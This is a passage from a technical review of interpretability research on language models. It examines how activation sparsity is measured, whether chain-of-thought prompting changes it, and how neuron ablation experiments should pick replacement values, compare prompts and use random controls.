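| Gemma 3 | 1B: 50%, 4B: 59%, 12B: 69%, 27B: 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 44%, 3B: 50%, 8B: 52% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 47%, 1.5B: 50%, 3B: 71%, 7B: 61%, 14B: 72%, 32B: 66% |

Larger models generally tolerate more removal, though the Qwen models do not follow a smooth trend. Training a model to follow instructions also changes its critical sparsity, which rose from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B but fell from 71% to 60% in Qwen2.5 3B. Critical sparsity again depends on the quantity chosen. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 52% for the full activations but only 28% for the gate outputs.

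Luo and colleagues found almost no effect of size. They trained their own models, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and similar proportions, and estimated the share of active neurons that each would reach with unlimited training data. From the smallest model to the largest, this share fell by 2.7 percentage points with SiLU and rose by 1.7 with ReLU. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trend in the table, since most of the models there are larger than any of these. But some of that trend may come from differences in training or shape, which Luo and colleagues controlled and the developers of the released models did not.

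Estimates for similar models can also differ widely. *Prox* reports that removing the 70% of activations closest to zero raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the gated models it tested. In Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Llama 3 8B lost a lot of accuracy on questions about everyday physics when fewer than 20% of its units were off. Song and colleagues' method covers attention heads as well as feed-forward neurons, and they measured accuracy instead of perplexity, which may explain part of the gap. A functional sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which components were removed, how they were chosen, what task was tested and how much loss was allowed.

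### What the number leaves out

A sparsity score does not show which neurons are most active. The vectors (4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 4, 0.1, 0.1) get the same score on every measure above. If a role instruction changed a layer's activations from the first vector to the second, a different neuron would dominate but the sparsity would stay the same. When sparsity does change, the change does not show which neurons to examine.

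Small activations can matter even when sparsity is high. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and 10,000 others have an activation of 0.01, all with output vectors of length 1 that point the same way. The large neuron holds 99% of the energy because energy uses squares, but it moves the residual stream by only 10, while the small ones together move it by 100. Real output vectors are not aligned like this, but small activations still have a combined effect. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed small values from the inputs to the weight matrices of Llama 3 8B, in both the attention and feed-forward layers. Perplexity rose from 6.75 to 8.34 when they removed half of the values and to 11.62 when they removed 60%. They then trained a fixed vector for each layer to compensate, which lowered perplexity to 7.83 and 9.63, respectively. That vector is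 the same for every text, so part of what the small values had supplied was probably a constant contribution that later layers relied on.

Activation size is also an imperfect guide to which neurons matter. Song and colleagues compared ranking neurons by activation size with ranking them by the activation multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much the model's output would change without the neuron. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the second ranking preserved answer quality better when the same number of neurons were active. A size threshold therefore discards some neurons that have more influence than some it keeps.

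Activation can be sparse even when a network has no real pattern to learn. Li, You and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with random labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Sparsity also appeared when the pictures were random noise. The researchers suspect that sparsity comes from the way training adjusts the weights, in which case it is no evidence that each active neuron stands for something recognisable.

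### Sparse at one token, selective across many

A claim that some neurons are "reasoning neurons" or belong to a role concerns how each neuron behaves across inputs. The measures so far describe all the neurons at one input. Neuroscientists call these two properties lifetime sparseness and population sparseness. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both with the same formula:

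$$S=\frac{1-\big(\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i\big)^2\Big/\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i^2}{1-\tfrac1n}$$

For population sparseness, $r_i$ is the response of neuron $i$ to one input. For lifetime sparseness, it is one neuron's response to input $i$. In both cases, a sparseness of 0 means that all responses are equal, and 1 means that a single response accounts for all the activity.

Suppose a layer of four neurons produces (4, 0, 0, 0) for each of four prompts. Its population sparseness is 1, but the active neuron has a lifetime sparseness of 0 because it responds equally to all four prompts. Suppose another layer produces (4, 4, 4, 4) for one prompt and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for the other three. Its population sparseness is 0 for every prompt, but each neuron is highly selective, with a lifetime sparseness of 0.95. In several coding schemes modelled on the visual system, a common index of lifetime sparseness was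 likewise uncorrelated with population sparseness.

Li, You and colleagues checked whether the sparsity of T5 came from a small group of neurons that were always active. They recorded the first layer at 409,600 token positions. About 93.5% of its neurons were active less than 10% of the time, a few were active about half the time, and none was always inactive. Different tokens thus use different neurons, so a critical sparsity of 52% doesn't mean that a model can do without the same 52% of its neurons for every token.

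Researchers should also compute sparsity at each token before averaging, because averaging the activations first can hide sparsity. Suppose four tokens produce the activations (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4). Each has a Hoyer sparsity of 1, but their average, (1, 1, 1, 1), has a Hoyer sparsity of 0. If activations are averaged first, a longer text that uses more varied neurons could therefore look less sparse than a short one, even if activity were equally concentrated at every token.

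## Does chain-of-thought prompting make activations sparser?

Some studies have found sparser activations under chain-of-thought prompting, and others have found denser ones. Researchers also disagree about what sparse activity means. Some think it shows focus, because the written steps narrow the task and the model needs fewer units at each token. Others think it shows difficulty, because a model uses many units on familiar material and few on unfamiliar material. If chain-of-thought prompting makes a question easier to answer, activity just before the answer should be sparser under the first interpretation and denser under the second.

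### Counts of active neurons

In *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2024) expected chain-of-thought prompts to activate more neurons, because worked examples contain more cues to what a model learned in training. They gave Llama 2 13B and three Gemma 2 models 50 questions from each of nine datasets covering arithmetic, common sense and simple symbol puzzles. In the last 20 layers, they measured the share of feed-forward neurons with an activation above zero and the average activation of those neurons. Chain-of-thought prompts raised the share, most clearly in the final layer, and lowered the average. They took this as partial support for the idea that the prompts make a model retrieve more of its knowledge.

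The same three researchers and two co-authors got a different result in a larger study a few months later. Yang and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on the full test sets. At each token of the reply, they counted the neurons with positive activations across all layers, then averaged the counts over tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, chain-of-thought prompts generally lowered this average. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it fell from about 820,000 to about 790,000. The model has 2,293,760 feed-forward neurons (80 layers of 28,672), so the active share fell from 35.7% to 34.4%.

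A share near 35% suggests that the researchers counted positive gate outputs rather than positive full activations. The sign of a gated neuron's full activation is arbitrary, so about half of the full activations should be positive under any prompt. If they did count gate outputs, slightly fewer gates were open under chain-of-thought prompts.

The difference could also come from the different words in the replies to the two prompts. The solved examples in the direct prompt end in sentences like "The answer is (a)." Suppose each token of such a sentence activates 820,000 neurons and each token of reasoning activates 785,000, under either prompt. A direct reply of five tokens would then average 820,000, and a reply with 30 tokens of reasoning followed by the same five would average 790,000. The averages would differ as reported even if the prompt did not change how neurons respond to a given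 kind of token.

The largest differences were in the last third of the layers, and their direction depended on the task. Chain-of-thought prompts reduced the number of active neurons in these layers on tasks with open-ended answers, such as the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, but increased it on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as AQuA and Coin Flip. In Coin Flip, the model must work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone. On AQuA, the number of active neurons rose in the late layers but fell in total. If the 70B model follows this pattern, its earlier layers must have lost more than 30,000 active neurons.

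Yang and colleagues hypothesize that chain-of-thought prompting acts as a "pruner" when there are many possible answers and as an "amplifier" when the model must choose among a few options. They did not disable any neurons or check whether the extra late-layer neurons are related to the answer options.

Their accuracy figures are also evidence against a simple version of the focus reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy on GSM8K from 18% to 78% while the late-layer count fell, and raised accuracy on Coin Flip from 46% to 100% while the count rose. So the prompts can improve accuracy without reducing late-layer activity.

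Yang and colleagues also suggest that the lower count is linked to the model's greater certainty under chain-of-thought prompts, which concentrated its probabilities on fewer answer options. However, they measured this certainty only at the final answer, while the neuron count covers the whole reply. Certainty at the final answer can differ a lot from certainty across the reply. On GSM8K, Yang, Zhao and Li found that the tokens a model wrote had an average probability of about 0.95 under the direct prompt and 0.85 under the chain-of-thought prompt, even though the model was more certain of its final answer after writing the steps.

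Both studies' measurements may be right, since the number of active neurons can rise in the final layer while the total falls. But one group of researchers took an increase as evidence of wider knowledge retrieval, and the other took a decrease as evidence of focus. Neither count is strong evidence for its explanation, because the opposite count would have fitted a similar one.

### Sparser activations before the first step

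In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) studied two older models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 2.8B, on GSM8K. Their chain-of-thought prompt had three worked examples before the question, and their direct prompt had only the question. They measured how many coordinates of the residual stream were close to zero at layer 2, at the last token of the prompt. More coordinates were close to zero under the chain-of-thought prompt, especially in the larger model. They interpret this as more focused and modular computation.

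The model has not written any reasoning steps by the last token of the prompt, so the sparsity there must come from something in the prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt has examples, those examples contain steps, and it is several times longer than the other prompt. Comparing it with a prompt containing three examples of the same length that give only answers would test whether the steps matter. The researchers also limited inputs to 256 tokens, which three worked examples can nearly fill, so the limit may have cut some questions short.

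It is also unclear whether the larger model responds more strongly. The comparison mixes model size with depth, because layer 2 is about a third of the way through the 6 layers of Pythia 70M but only a sixteenth of the way through the 32 layers of Pythia 2.8B. The measure also uses a fixed threshold, so it depends on the overall scale of the activations.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein report that chain-of-thought prompting also makes the model's features easier to interpret. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, had GPT-3.5 describe 50 features per prompt type, and tested how well each description predicted where its feature would be active. In Pythia 2.8B, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.056 for the chain-of-thought features and −0.013 for the others. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but even the chain-of-thought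 descriptions had almost no predictive value.

### When random features beat the top-ranked ones

The same study also includes an intervention, which is more informative than a count. The researchers ran a question with a direct prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt, and used an autoencoder to turn the activation at the last prompt token into feature values. They replaced K of the values in the direct run with the corresponding values from the chain-of-thought run, converted the result back into an activation, and let the model continue. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

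In Pythia 2.8B, replacing only the two features that differed most between the prompts raised the log-probability of the answer by more than 2.5, making it about 12 times as likely. With an autoencoder that had twice as many features, it rose by more than 3.2. As the number of replaced features grew to 128, the gains settled at about 1.8 and 2.4. In Pythia 70M, the same replacement did not help, and with the smaller autoencoder it eventually lowered the log-probability by about 8.

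Surprisingly, in the larger model, K features chosen at random as a control often raised the log-probability more than the K features that had changed most. Chen, Plaat and van Stein give an improvement from 1.2 to 4.3 as an example, without stating the unit. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, which a ranking by size of change misses.

If they are right, this is a problem for any study that looks for the cause of a prompt's effect among the units that changed most. But the result has other possible explanations, and one depends on where the random features came from. In the description of the method, they are drawn from the full dictionary of features, but in the discussion of the results, they are features that the chain-of-thought prompt had activated. The smaller dictionary for Pythia 2.8B has 10,240 features. If about 100 of them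 were active in either run, a random pair from the full dictionary would contain an active one only about 2% of the time. The rest of the time, the experiment would replace zero with zero. A large gain would then have to come from something else, perhaps the autoencoder itself, which alters the activation a little even when nothing is replaced. A run with K = 0 would measure this effect.

The separate autoencoders for the two prompts also complicate the swap. Feature 500 in one has no connection to feature 500 in the other, so if each run used its own autoencoder, the swap exchanged values between unrelated features. If a single autoencoder handled both runs, it had to represent a kind of activation that was not in its training data.

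Even a clean result would not show what information the features carry. The experiment scores the answer immediately after the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning steps. The three worked examples in the longer prompt show the model that it should reply with a number, but the direct prompt doesn't. Any feature from the longer prompt that signals "a short arithmetic answer comes next" might therefore help. If so, random features would do well because the signal is general, and features from a prompt with answer-only examples would do just as well.

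### Harder questions and sparser states

The interpretation that sparsity reflects question difficulty comes from Jin and colleagues, who measured how concentrated the residual stream is in the final layer, at the last token of the prompt. They used prompts that ask for an answer without written reasoning because they found the effects under chain-of-thought prompting "noticeably less stable". Their evidence therefore concerns question difficulty, and any conclusion about chain-of-thought prompting is an extrapolation.

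On MATH-500, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, they report correlations above 0.89 in absolute value between difficulty level and sparsity for Qwen2.5-7B. They seem to have calculated these correlations from the averages for the five levels. Averaging removes the variation between individual problems, so the five averages can lie almost on a line even if the individual problems are widely scattered.

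Their results for single problems are much weaker. On DeepMath-103K, which rates each problem's difficulty on a scale of about 1 to 10, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in sparsity. They report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the 7B model, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small. The direction of the correlation also depends on the layer, since it was slightly negative (−0.09) in layer 8 of the 1.5B model.

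Jin and colleagues also made questions harder in a controlled way, by adding five or ten plausible wrong options to ten-option multiple-choice questions. The final state became sparser in nearly all 14 subjects. In another test, they placed a long background text before each question and lengthened it from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The final layers again became sparser, while the middle layers hardly changed. The second result weakens the first, because extra options also make the prompt longer. Comparing plausible and absurd wrong options of the same total length would have been a better test.

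Their experiment on conflicting knowledge mostly avoids this problem. It compares a true statement with a version in which one term is wrong, such as one saying that an equation shows the equality of nine expressions instead of two. In Qwen2.5-3B, the false versions produced sparser states by three measures, raising top-5% energy by about 0.06 and Hoyer sparsity by 0.04, and lowering effective rank by 0.03.

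But is this difficulty? A further experiment suggests that strangeness may be a better word. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B what colour mangoes are on the inside and put different texts before the question:

| Text before the question | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|
| A related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white.") | 0.57 |
| An irrelevant fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa.") | 0.58 |
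| A false statement ("On the inside, bananas are green.") | 0.60 |
| A random word ("Promotion") | 0.76 |

The random word had by far the largest effect, although it shortens the prompt and hardly makes the question harder. Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. They think a model develops broad, distributed representations of the patterns it has mastered, and that anything further from its training data activates fewer dimensions.

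To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial facts linked by logical rules. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, top-5% energy after 1,500 steps was 30.3% for memorised facts, 30.5% for facts of medium difficulty and 30.8% for the hardest. The smaller models showed no clear trend. In a longer run, top-5% energy on training examples rose from 27.5% to about 32%, then fell back to about 28% while accuracy stayed near 75%. The researchers interpret this as two phases, in which the model first selects a few useful dimensions and later spreads what it has learned over more of them. The fall fits the familiarity account, but the half-point difference between easy and hard facts is small, and the artificial task differs greatly from mathematics.

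They also offer a mathematical derivation of the two phases, but it doesn't explain this training run. It concerns the average absolute activation, $N$, in a simplified model. In the first phase,

$$\frac{dN}{dt}\le -\lambda\,(N-\varepsilon)+B$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay (a pull towards zero during training), $B$ limits all other influences and $\varepsilon$ is a small smoothing constant. $N$ must fall whenever it exceeds $\varepsilon + B/\lambda$. However, the researchers trained their small models without weight decay. With $\lambda = 0$, the inequality no longer forces $N$ to fall. And $N$ measures size more than sparsity: halving every activation halves $N$ and leaves top-5% energy exactly as it was.

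Jin and colleagues also used the measure to choose worked examples whose sparsity matched that of the question. Their method scored 76.6% on MATH-500, and the best competing method scored 75.2%, a difference of seven questions out of 500.

### Wrong answers that use more neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, found that a reasoning model used far fewer neurons in correct solutions than in wrong ones. This looks like the reverse of what we should see if sparsity is a sign that the model is struggling. The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model write 64 solutions to each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They counted a feed-forward neuron as active if it added more than a threshold amount to the score of the token being written, and then counted the distinct neurons active anywhere in a solution.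 The gap remained when they compared solutions after the same number of tokens, so it doesn't come only from wrong solutions being longer.

Easy problems alone don't explain the link between fewer active neurons and correct answers, because the link also appears among solutions to the same problem. When the researchers chose the solution with the fewest active neurons for each problem, they scored 85.0% on two years of AIME problems, while the average solution scored 74.6%. The rule failed on programming tasks, though. On HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises, it scored 92.7%, while the average solution scored 96.0%.

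*Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports a result in the same direction on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark to which Jin and colleagues added wrong options. The models activated more distinct neurons on questions they answered wrongly than on those they answered correctly (t = −3.57, p < 0.001).

The contradiction with Jin and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a count of distinct neurons measures how many different neurons are active over a whole text, not how many are active at each token. Suppose two solutions have ten tokens each. In the first, the same 100 neurons are active at every token, so the count is 100. In the second, only 50 neurons are active at each token, but they are different every time, so the count is 500 even though activations are sparser at every token. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that the wrong solutions kept changing strategy, which would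 raise the count in the same way.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the methods?

The studies differ in nearly every choice that affects a sparsity score:

| Study | Measure | Place | Sparser, or fewer neurons, when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhao and Li | Share of feed-forward neurons above zero | Last 20 layers | The prompt is direct |
| Yang and colleagues | Number of feed-forward neurons above zero | All layers, averaged over the reply | The prompt is chain-of-thought |
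| Chen, Plaat and van Stein | Share of stream coordinates near zero | Layer 2, end of the prompt | The prompt is chain-of-thought |
| Jin and colleagues | Concentration of the stream | Last layer, end of the prompt | The input is harder or stranger |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Distinct feed-forward neurons | Whole solution | The solution is correct |

Measuring sparsity in the residual stream instead of in the neurons could by itself reverse a result. If only one neuron in a layer is active and its output vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), the neuron activations are as sparse as possible, but the vector added to the stream is perfectly even. If four neurons are active and their contributions cancel in all coordinates but one, the activations are dense and the added vector is sparse.

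The stream also has a few coordinates with extreme values, which may dominate the scores of Jin and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 5% of coordinates are only 77 of 1,536. Top-5% energy could rise because the model concentrates its activity in a few useful dimensions, or because ordinary coordinates shrink while the extreme ones stay the same. Recomputing the score without the extreme coordinates would show which happens.

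Layer and token position also matter. Jin and colleagues found a clear effect only near the end of the network, but Chen, Plaat and van Stein measured near the beginning. Yang and colleagues averaged over the reply, while the other two studies did not examine the reply.

The sparser stream in Pythia is as likely to come from the examples themselves as from the length they add to the prompt. Jin and colleagues found sparser states with longer inputs, but their inputs were thousands of tokens long and the effect was absent from the middle layers, so it may not apply to a few hundred tokens at layer 2.

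The measurements don't strictly contradict one another, because no two of these studies measured the same thing in the same place, but the interpretations do conflict. A sparse state can't be evidence of focus whenever the model does well and of difficulty whenever it does badly, unless something other than sparsity distinguishes the two.

### An experiment that could decide

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, come closest to a direct test. They gave one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. The model normally writes a long passage of reasoning before its answer, but in half of the runs the researchers forced it to leave that passage empty. They trained an autoencoder on the stream at layer 13 for each mode and examined the 20 features with the largest total activation. These features had a mean activation of about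 9.0 and a maximum of about 75 with reasoning, compared with 11.7 and 60 without it. The strongest feature made up roughly 42% of the 20 features' total with reasoning and 26% without, and the researchers describe the reasoning mode as sparser.

Their method limits what can be concluded from this. Both autoencoders allow a fixed number of active features per token, 20 by the end of training, so that number could not differ between modes. The autoencoders are also separate, so one may use a single feature for something that the other divides among several. Problem difficulty made little difference. The strongest feature in the reasoning mode averaged 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones. This doesn't refute Jin and colleagues, who also found little difference in the middle of the network.

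A better experiment would keep the single model and the graded problems but record the neurons and the stream directly. The two prompts should differ only in their instruction, as they do in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026). To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the text, the researchers would follow each instruction with one of three fixed texts of equal length:

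- neutral filler
- a correct worked solution to the question, without its final answer sentence
- a worked solution to a different question, also without its final answer sentence

Each text would end with "The answer is", and the researchers would record the activations in every layer at the word "is", where the model is about to answer. They would measure sparsity in several ways that don't depend on scale, such as the Gini index and top-k energy. To measure difficulty, they would sample many answers to each question under the direct prompt and note how often the model gets it right.

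If sparsity reflects focus, the state should be sparser after the correct solution than after the unrelated one; if it reflects difficulty, the state should be denser. In either case, the difference should be largest on questions that the model rarely answers correctly without steps. If both solutions change sparsity by the same amount relative to the filler, the cause is probably features the two solutions share, such as digits and equals signs.

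Even a clear result would show only that sparsity correlates with success. To test whether sparsity helps, the researchers could run the model with the direct prompt and set the smallest activations to zero until each layer was as sparse as under the chain-of-thought prompt. If accuracy rose towards the chain-of-thought level, sparsity would be part of the explanation. If accuracy stayed the same or fell, the sparser activity would more likely be a by-product of whatever makes the prompt work.

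## How is a neuron ablated, and what controls does the test need?

To ablate a neuron, researchers run the model on a prompt, overwrite the neuron's activation at one or more tokens, and let the rest of the computation continue as usual. If the answers get worse, the overwriting caused it. But the size of the effect depends on the value that the researchers write in, and they have several to choose from:

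| Value written in | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole activation | The neuron may rarely be near zero in normal use |
| Average over a dataset | Whatever varies across the dataset | The average may fall between the values the neuron really takes |
| Most common value | Whatever varies across the dataset | Some neurons have two common values |
| Value from another input | Information about the current input | It brings in information about the other input |
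| Constant that does the least harm | Whatever varies across the dataset | Researchers must search for it again for each task |
| Original value plus random noise | Some of the information, depending on the noise | Strong noise gives values outside the normal range |

### What each value removes and what it adds

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits an activation into its average and the current input's deviation from that average. If a neuron averages 5.0 and reaches 5.4 on some question, zeroing removes all 5.4, while replacing the activation with its average removes only the 0.4 specific to the question. Zeroing is the harsher test, and much of the damage it does may come from removing a constant contribution that carries no information about the question.

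Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing a neuron's activation with an average or a value from another input removes only what varies across the inputs used. This is a problem for prompting studies because the prompt is the same for every question. If researchers average over chain-of-thought runs, the ablation leaves in place any shift that the prompt causes on every question, which is what they want to study.

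Replacing a neuron's value can also insert false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and separate its harm from the harm of deleting information. If a question is about 12 books and the new value comes from a question about 30, later layers may calculate with 30. The new values may also form a combination that never occurs in normal use. Suppose that two neurons are each at 1 half the time, and that one is always at 0 when the other is at 1. Replacing each value with its average puts both neurons at 0.5.

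Only deletion reflects a component's importance, so Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x),\,M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. By definition, no other constant does less harm than the chosen one. A value taken at random from other inputs can't do less harm on average either, because its expected harm is an average over constants. Any extra harm from these alternatives must therefore come from spoofing.

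Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 33.0% as much harm as replacing it with the average, 17.7% as much as using a value from another sentence, and 11.1% as much as using zero. By these figures, nearly nine tenths of the importance a typical component appeared to have when zeroed was an artefact of zeroing. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the percentages may not apply to single neurons.

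Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, which they call the peak. If a neuron is at 0 on nine tokens out of ten and at 10 on the other, its peak is 0, but its average is 1, a value it never takes. When they overwrote a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peaks, 49.7% with averages and 48.0% with zeros. Values from random texts lowered it to between 18% and 27%. But in another model, RoBERTa, with 90% of the units overwritten, accuracy was 11.2% with zeros and only 6.4% with peaks.

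Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked the choice between zero and the average for feed-forward neurons. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task, they selected neurons that seemed important on at least half of the training examples, disabled them, and compared the result with disabling a random set of the same size:

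$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy with random set off}-\text{accuracy with selected set off}}{\text{accuracy with nothing off}}$$

With one method of selecting neurons, the average necessity was 0.49 whether the neurons were set to zero or to their average activation. With another, it was 0.50 with zeros and 0.45 with averages. The largest differences were in the two Llama 3.2 3B models, where using averages instead of zeros lowered necessity from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. So the choice between zeros and averages hardly affected the overall conclusion, though none of the tasks required the model to write out steps.

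Replacing a unit's activation with zero or with its average may have similar effects partly because many units average close to zero anyway. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 or more between the effects of the two methods in models whose average activations were tiny, such as Llama and Mistral. In GPT-2, whose averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

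*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits, sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. In one setting, replacing everything outside the circuit with values from other inputs led a standard score to rank the worse circuit higher in 8.4% of pairs. With zeros, this rose to 51.9%, about what chance would give. Averages aren't always safer than zeros. For example, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that averages gave more variable results in reward models, which score a language model's answers. It seems wise to use at least two replacement values and to distrust an effect that appears with only one.

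### The neuron and the change in the neuron

Disabling a neuron would not explain why a prompt works, even if the method were perfect. Suppose a neuron averages 5.0 under a direct prompt and 5.1 under a chain-of-thought prompt, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 logits to the correct answer's lead, which is 2 logits under the chain-of-thought prompt. Zeroing the neuron removes 2.55 logits, so the model answers wrongly. Replacing 5.1 with the direct-prompt average of 5.0 removes only 0.05 logits, and the answer stays the same.

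The model therefore needs the neuron, but the prompt's effect on the neuron hardly matters. Only activation replacement can show this, because it undoes the prompt's change and leaves the rest of the activation as it was.

The replacement value should come from the same question. If the neuron's activation on some question is 5.4 under the chain-of-thought prompt and 5.3 under the direct prompt, replacing 5.4 with 5.3 removes exactly the 0.1 that the chain-of-thought prompt added. Replacing it with 5.0, the direct prompt's average across questions, would also remove 0.3 that is due to the question.

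Taking the replacement value from the same question under another prompt also reduces spoofing, in which the value pushes the model towards the answer to a different question. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that values from an alternative input lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B more than zeros or averages did, because they pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

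*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the general case for this method. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", researchers can replace its activations with those from "The Louvre is in". This affects the parts of the model that process the landmark but not those that only detect that the sentence is in English, whereas zeroing the activations would affect both.

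Replacing activations is harder once the model starts generating text, because a token in a worked solution has no counterpart in an answer given without steps. Researchers can replace activations only at the question's tokens, or place the same worked solution after both prompts. If the model writes its own steps after the replacement, any drop in accuracy may come from changes in those steps as well as from the neurons' direct effect on the answer.

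### Two prompts, each with and without the ablation

Studies often disable neurons under only the prompt they want to explain. The minimum design for a claim about a prompt has four conditions:

| | Neurons intact | Neurons zeroed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Direct prompt | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Gap between prompts | 30 points | 30 points | |

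As with the digit-related neurons in the earlier example, zeroing these neurons leaves the accuracy gap between the two prompts unchanged, so they don't explain it. The direct prompt even loses a larger share of its accuracy, two thirds compared with one third for the chain-of-thought prompt. Someone who saw only the top row might mistake these for chain-of-thought neurons.

Suppose instead that zeroing lowered the chain-of-thought score to 30% and left the direct score at 30%. The prompt's advantage would then depend on the neurons, but not necessarily on a change in their activations. A neuron could have an activation of 5.0 under both prompts and help the model copy a result from its written steps, which a direct answer doesn't have. Activation replacement would have no effect on this neuron, because it would replace 5.0 with 5.0.

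The lowest and highest possible scores can distort the comparison. On a test with four options, guessing gives about 25%, so a direct prompt that scores 30% can lose only about 5 points, while a chain-of-thought prompt that scores 60% can lose about 35. Zeroing neurons that are needed under both prompts would lower both scores to about 25%. The gap between the prompts would disappear, and the neurons would wrongly appear to explain it.

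Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives an example of accuracy at each extreme. GPT-2 Small answered none of 200 addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On a copying task, it scored 99.5%, and a large loss of confidence might not have changed any answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still change in both cases. With chain-of-thought prompts, this measurement requires keeping the text before the answer fixed. Researchers can instead choose questions that the model sometimes answers correctly with both prompts.

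### Necessity and sufficiency

Activation replacement can run in both directions. Researchers can put direct-prompt values into the chain-of-thought run and see how much of the advantage disappears, which tests whether the change in the neurons is necessary. They can also put chain-of-thought values into the direct run and see how much of the advantage appears, which tests whether the change is sufficient. Let $A_C$ and $A_D$ be the accuracies under the chain-of-thought and direct prompts, and let an arrow show where the neurons' values come from:

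$$N=\frac{A_C-A_{C\leftarrow D}}{A_C-A_D},\qquad S=\frac{A_{D\leftarrow C}-A_D}{A_C-A_D}$$

For example, if the normal scores are 60% and 30%, and the two replacements give 45% and 33%, then $N$ is 0.5 and $S$ is 0.1. Half of the advantage depends on the change in these neurons, but that change alone produces only a tenth of it. The change may have its full effect only when combined with something else that the prompt supplies, such as the written steps.

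Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two directions can give different results. Suppose a prompt works only if it changes both group A and group B. Undoing either change removes the advantage, but transferring only one has no effect. If a change in either group is enough, transferring one gives the full advantage, but undoing one has no effect because the other remains. A study that tests only one direction could therefore miss neurons that matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that even a positive result has limits, because other components might produce the same effect equally well.

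Another way to test sufficiency is to keep the selected neurons and disable all the others. Arora and colleagues replace the activations of all neurons outside the set with their averages and measure how much of the model's performance remains, then do the same for the neurons in the set. A perfect set scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. But such a set also includes the neurons the model needs for every prompt, so it doesn't isolate what one prompt contributes.

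### Controls

A useful first check is whether the code disables the intended component. Huang found an existing program that was meant to zero single attention heads but zeroed part of the attention layer's output, where the contributions of all the heads had already mixed. Its measured effects correlated at only 0.057 with those of the corrected program, and the two programs had no heads in common among their five most important. The same mistake is possible with neurons. Zeroing entry 500 of a feed-forward layer's output, instead of entry 500 of its intermediate vector, removes everything the layer adds to one residual stream coordinate but doesn't disable any neuron.

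Disabling many units does some harm even when they are chosen at random. In *Different types of syntactic agreement*, replacing the activations of the 1% of units that responded most to grammar with average values lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, roughly three quarters as much.

The random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones, and the test needs more than one random set. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five attention heads with the same distribution over layers as the selected set. On 100 held-out examples, disabling one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for the control heads. None of the 1,000 sets had as large an effect as the selected set.

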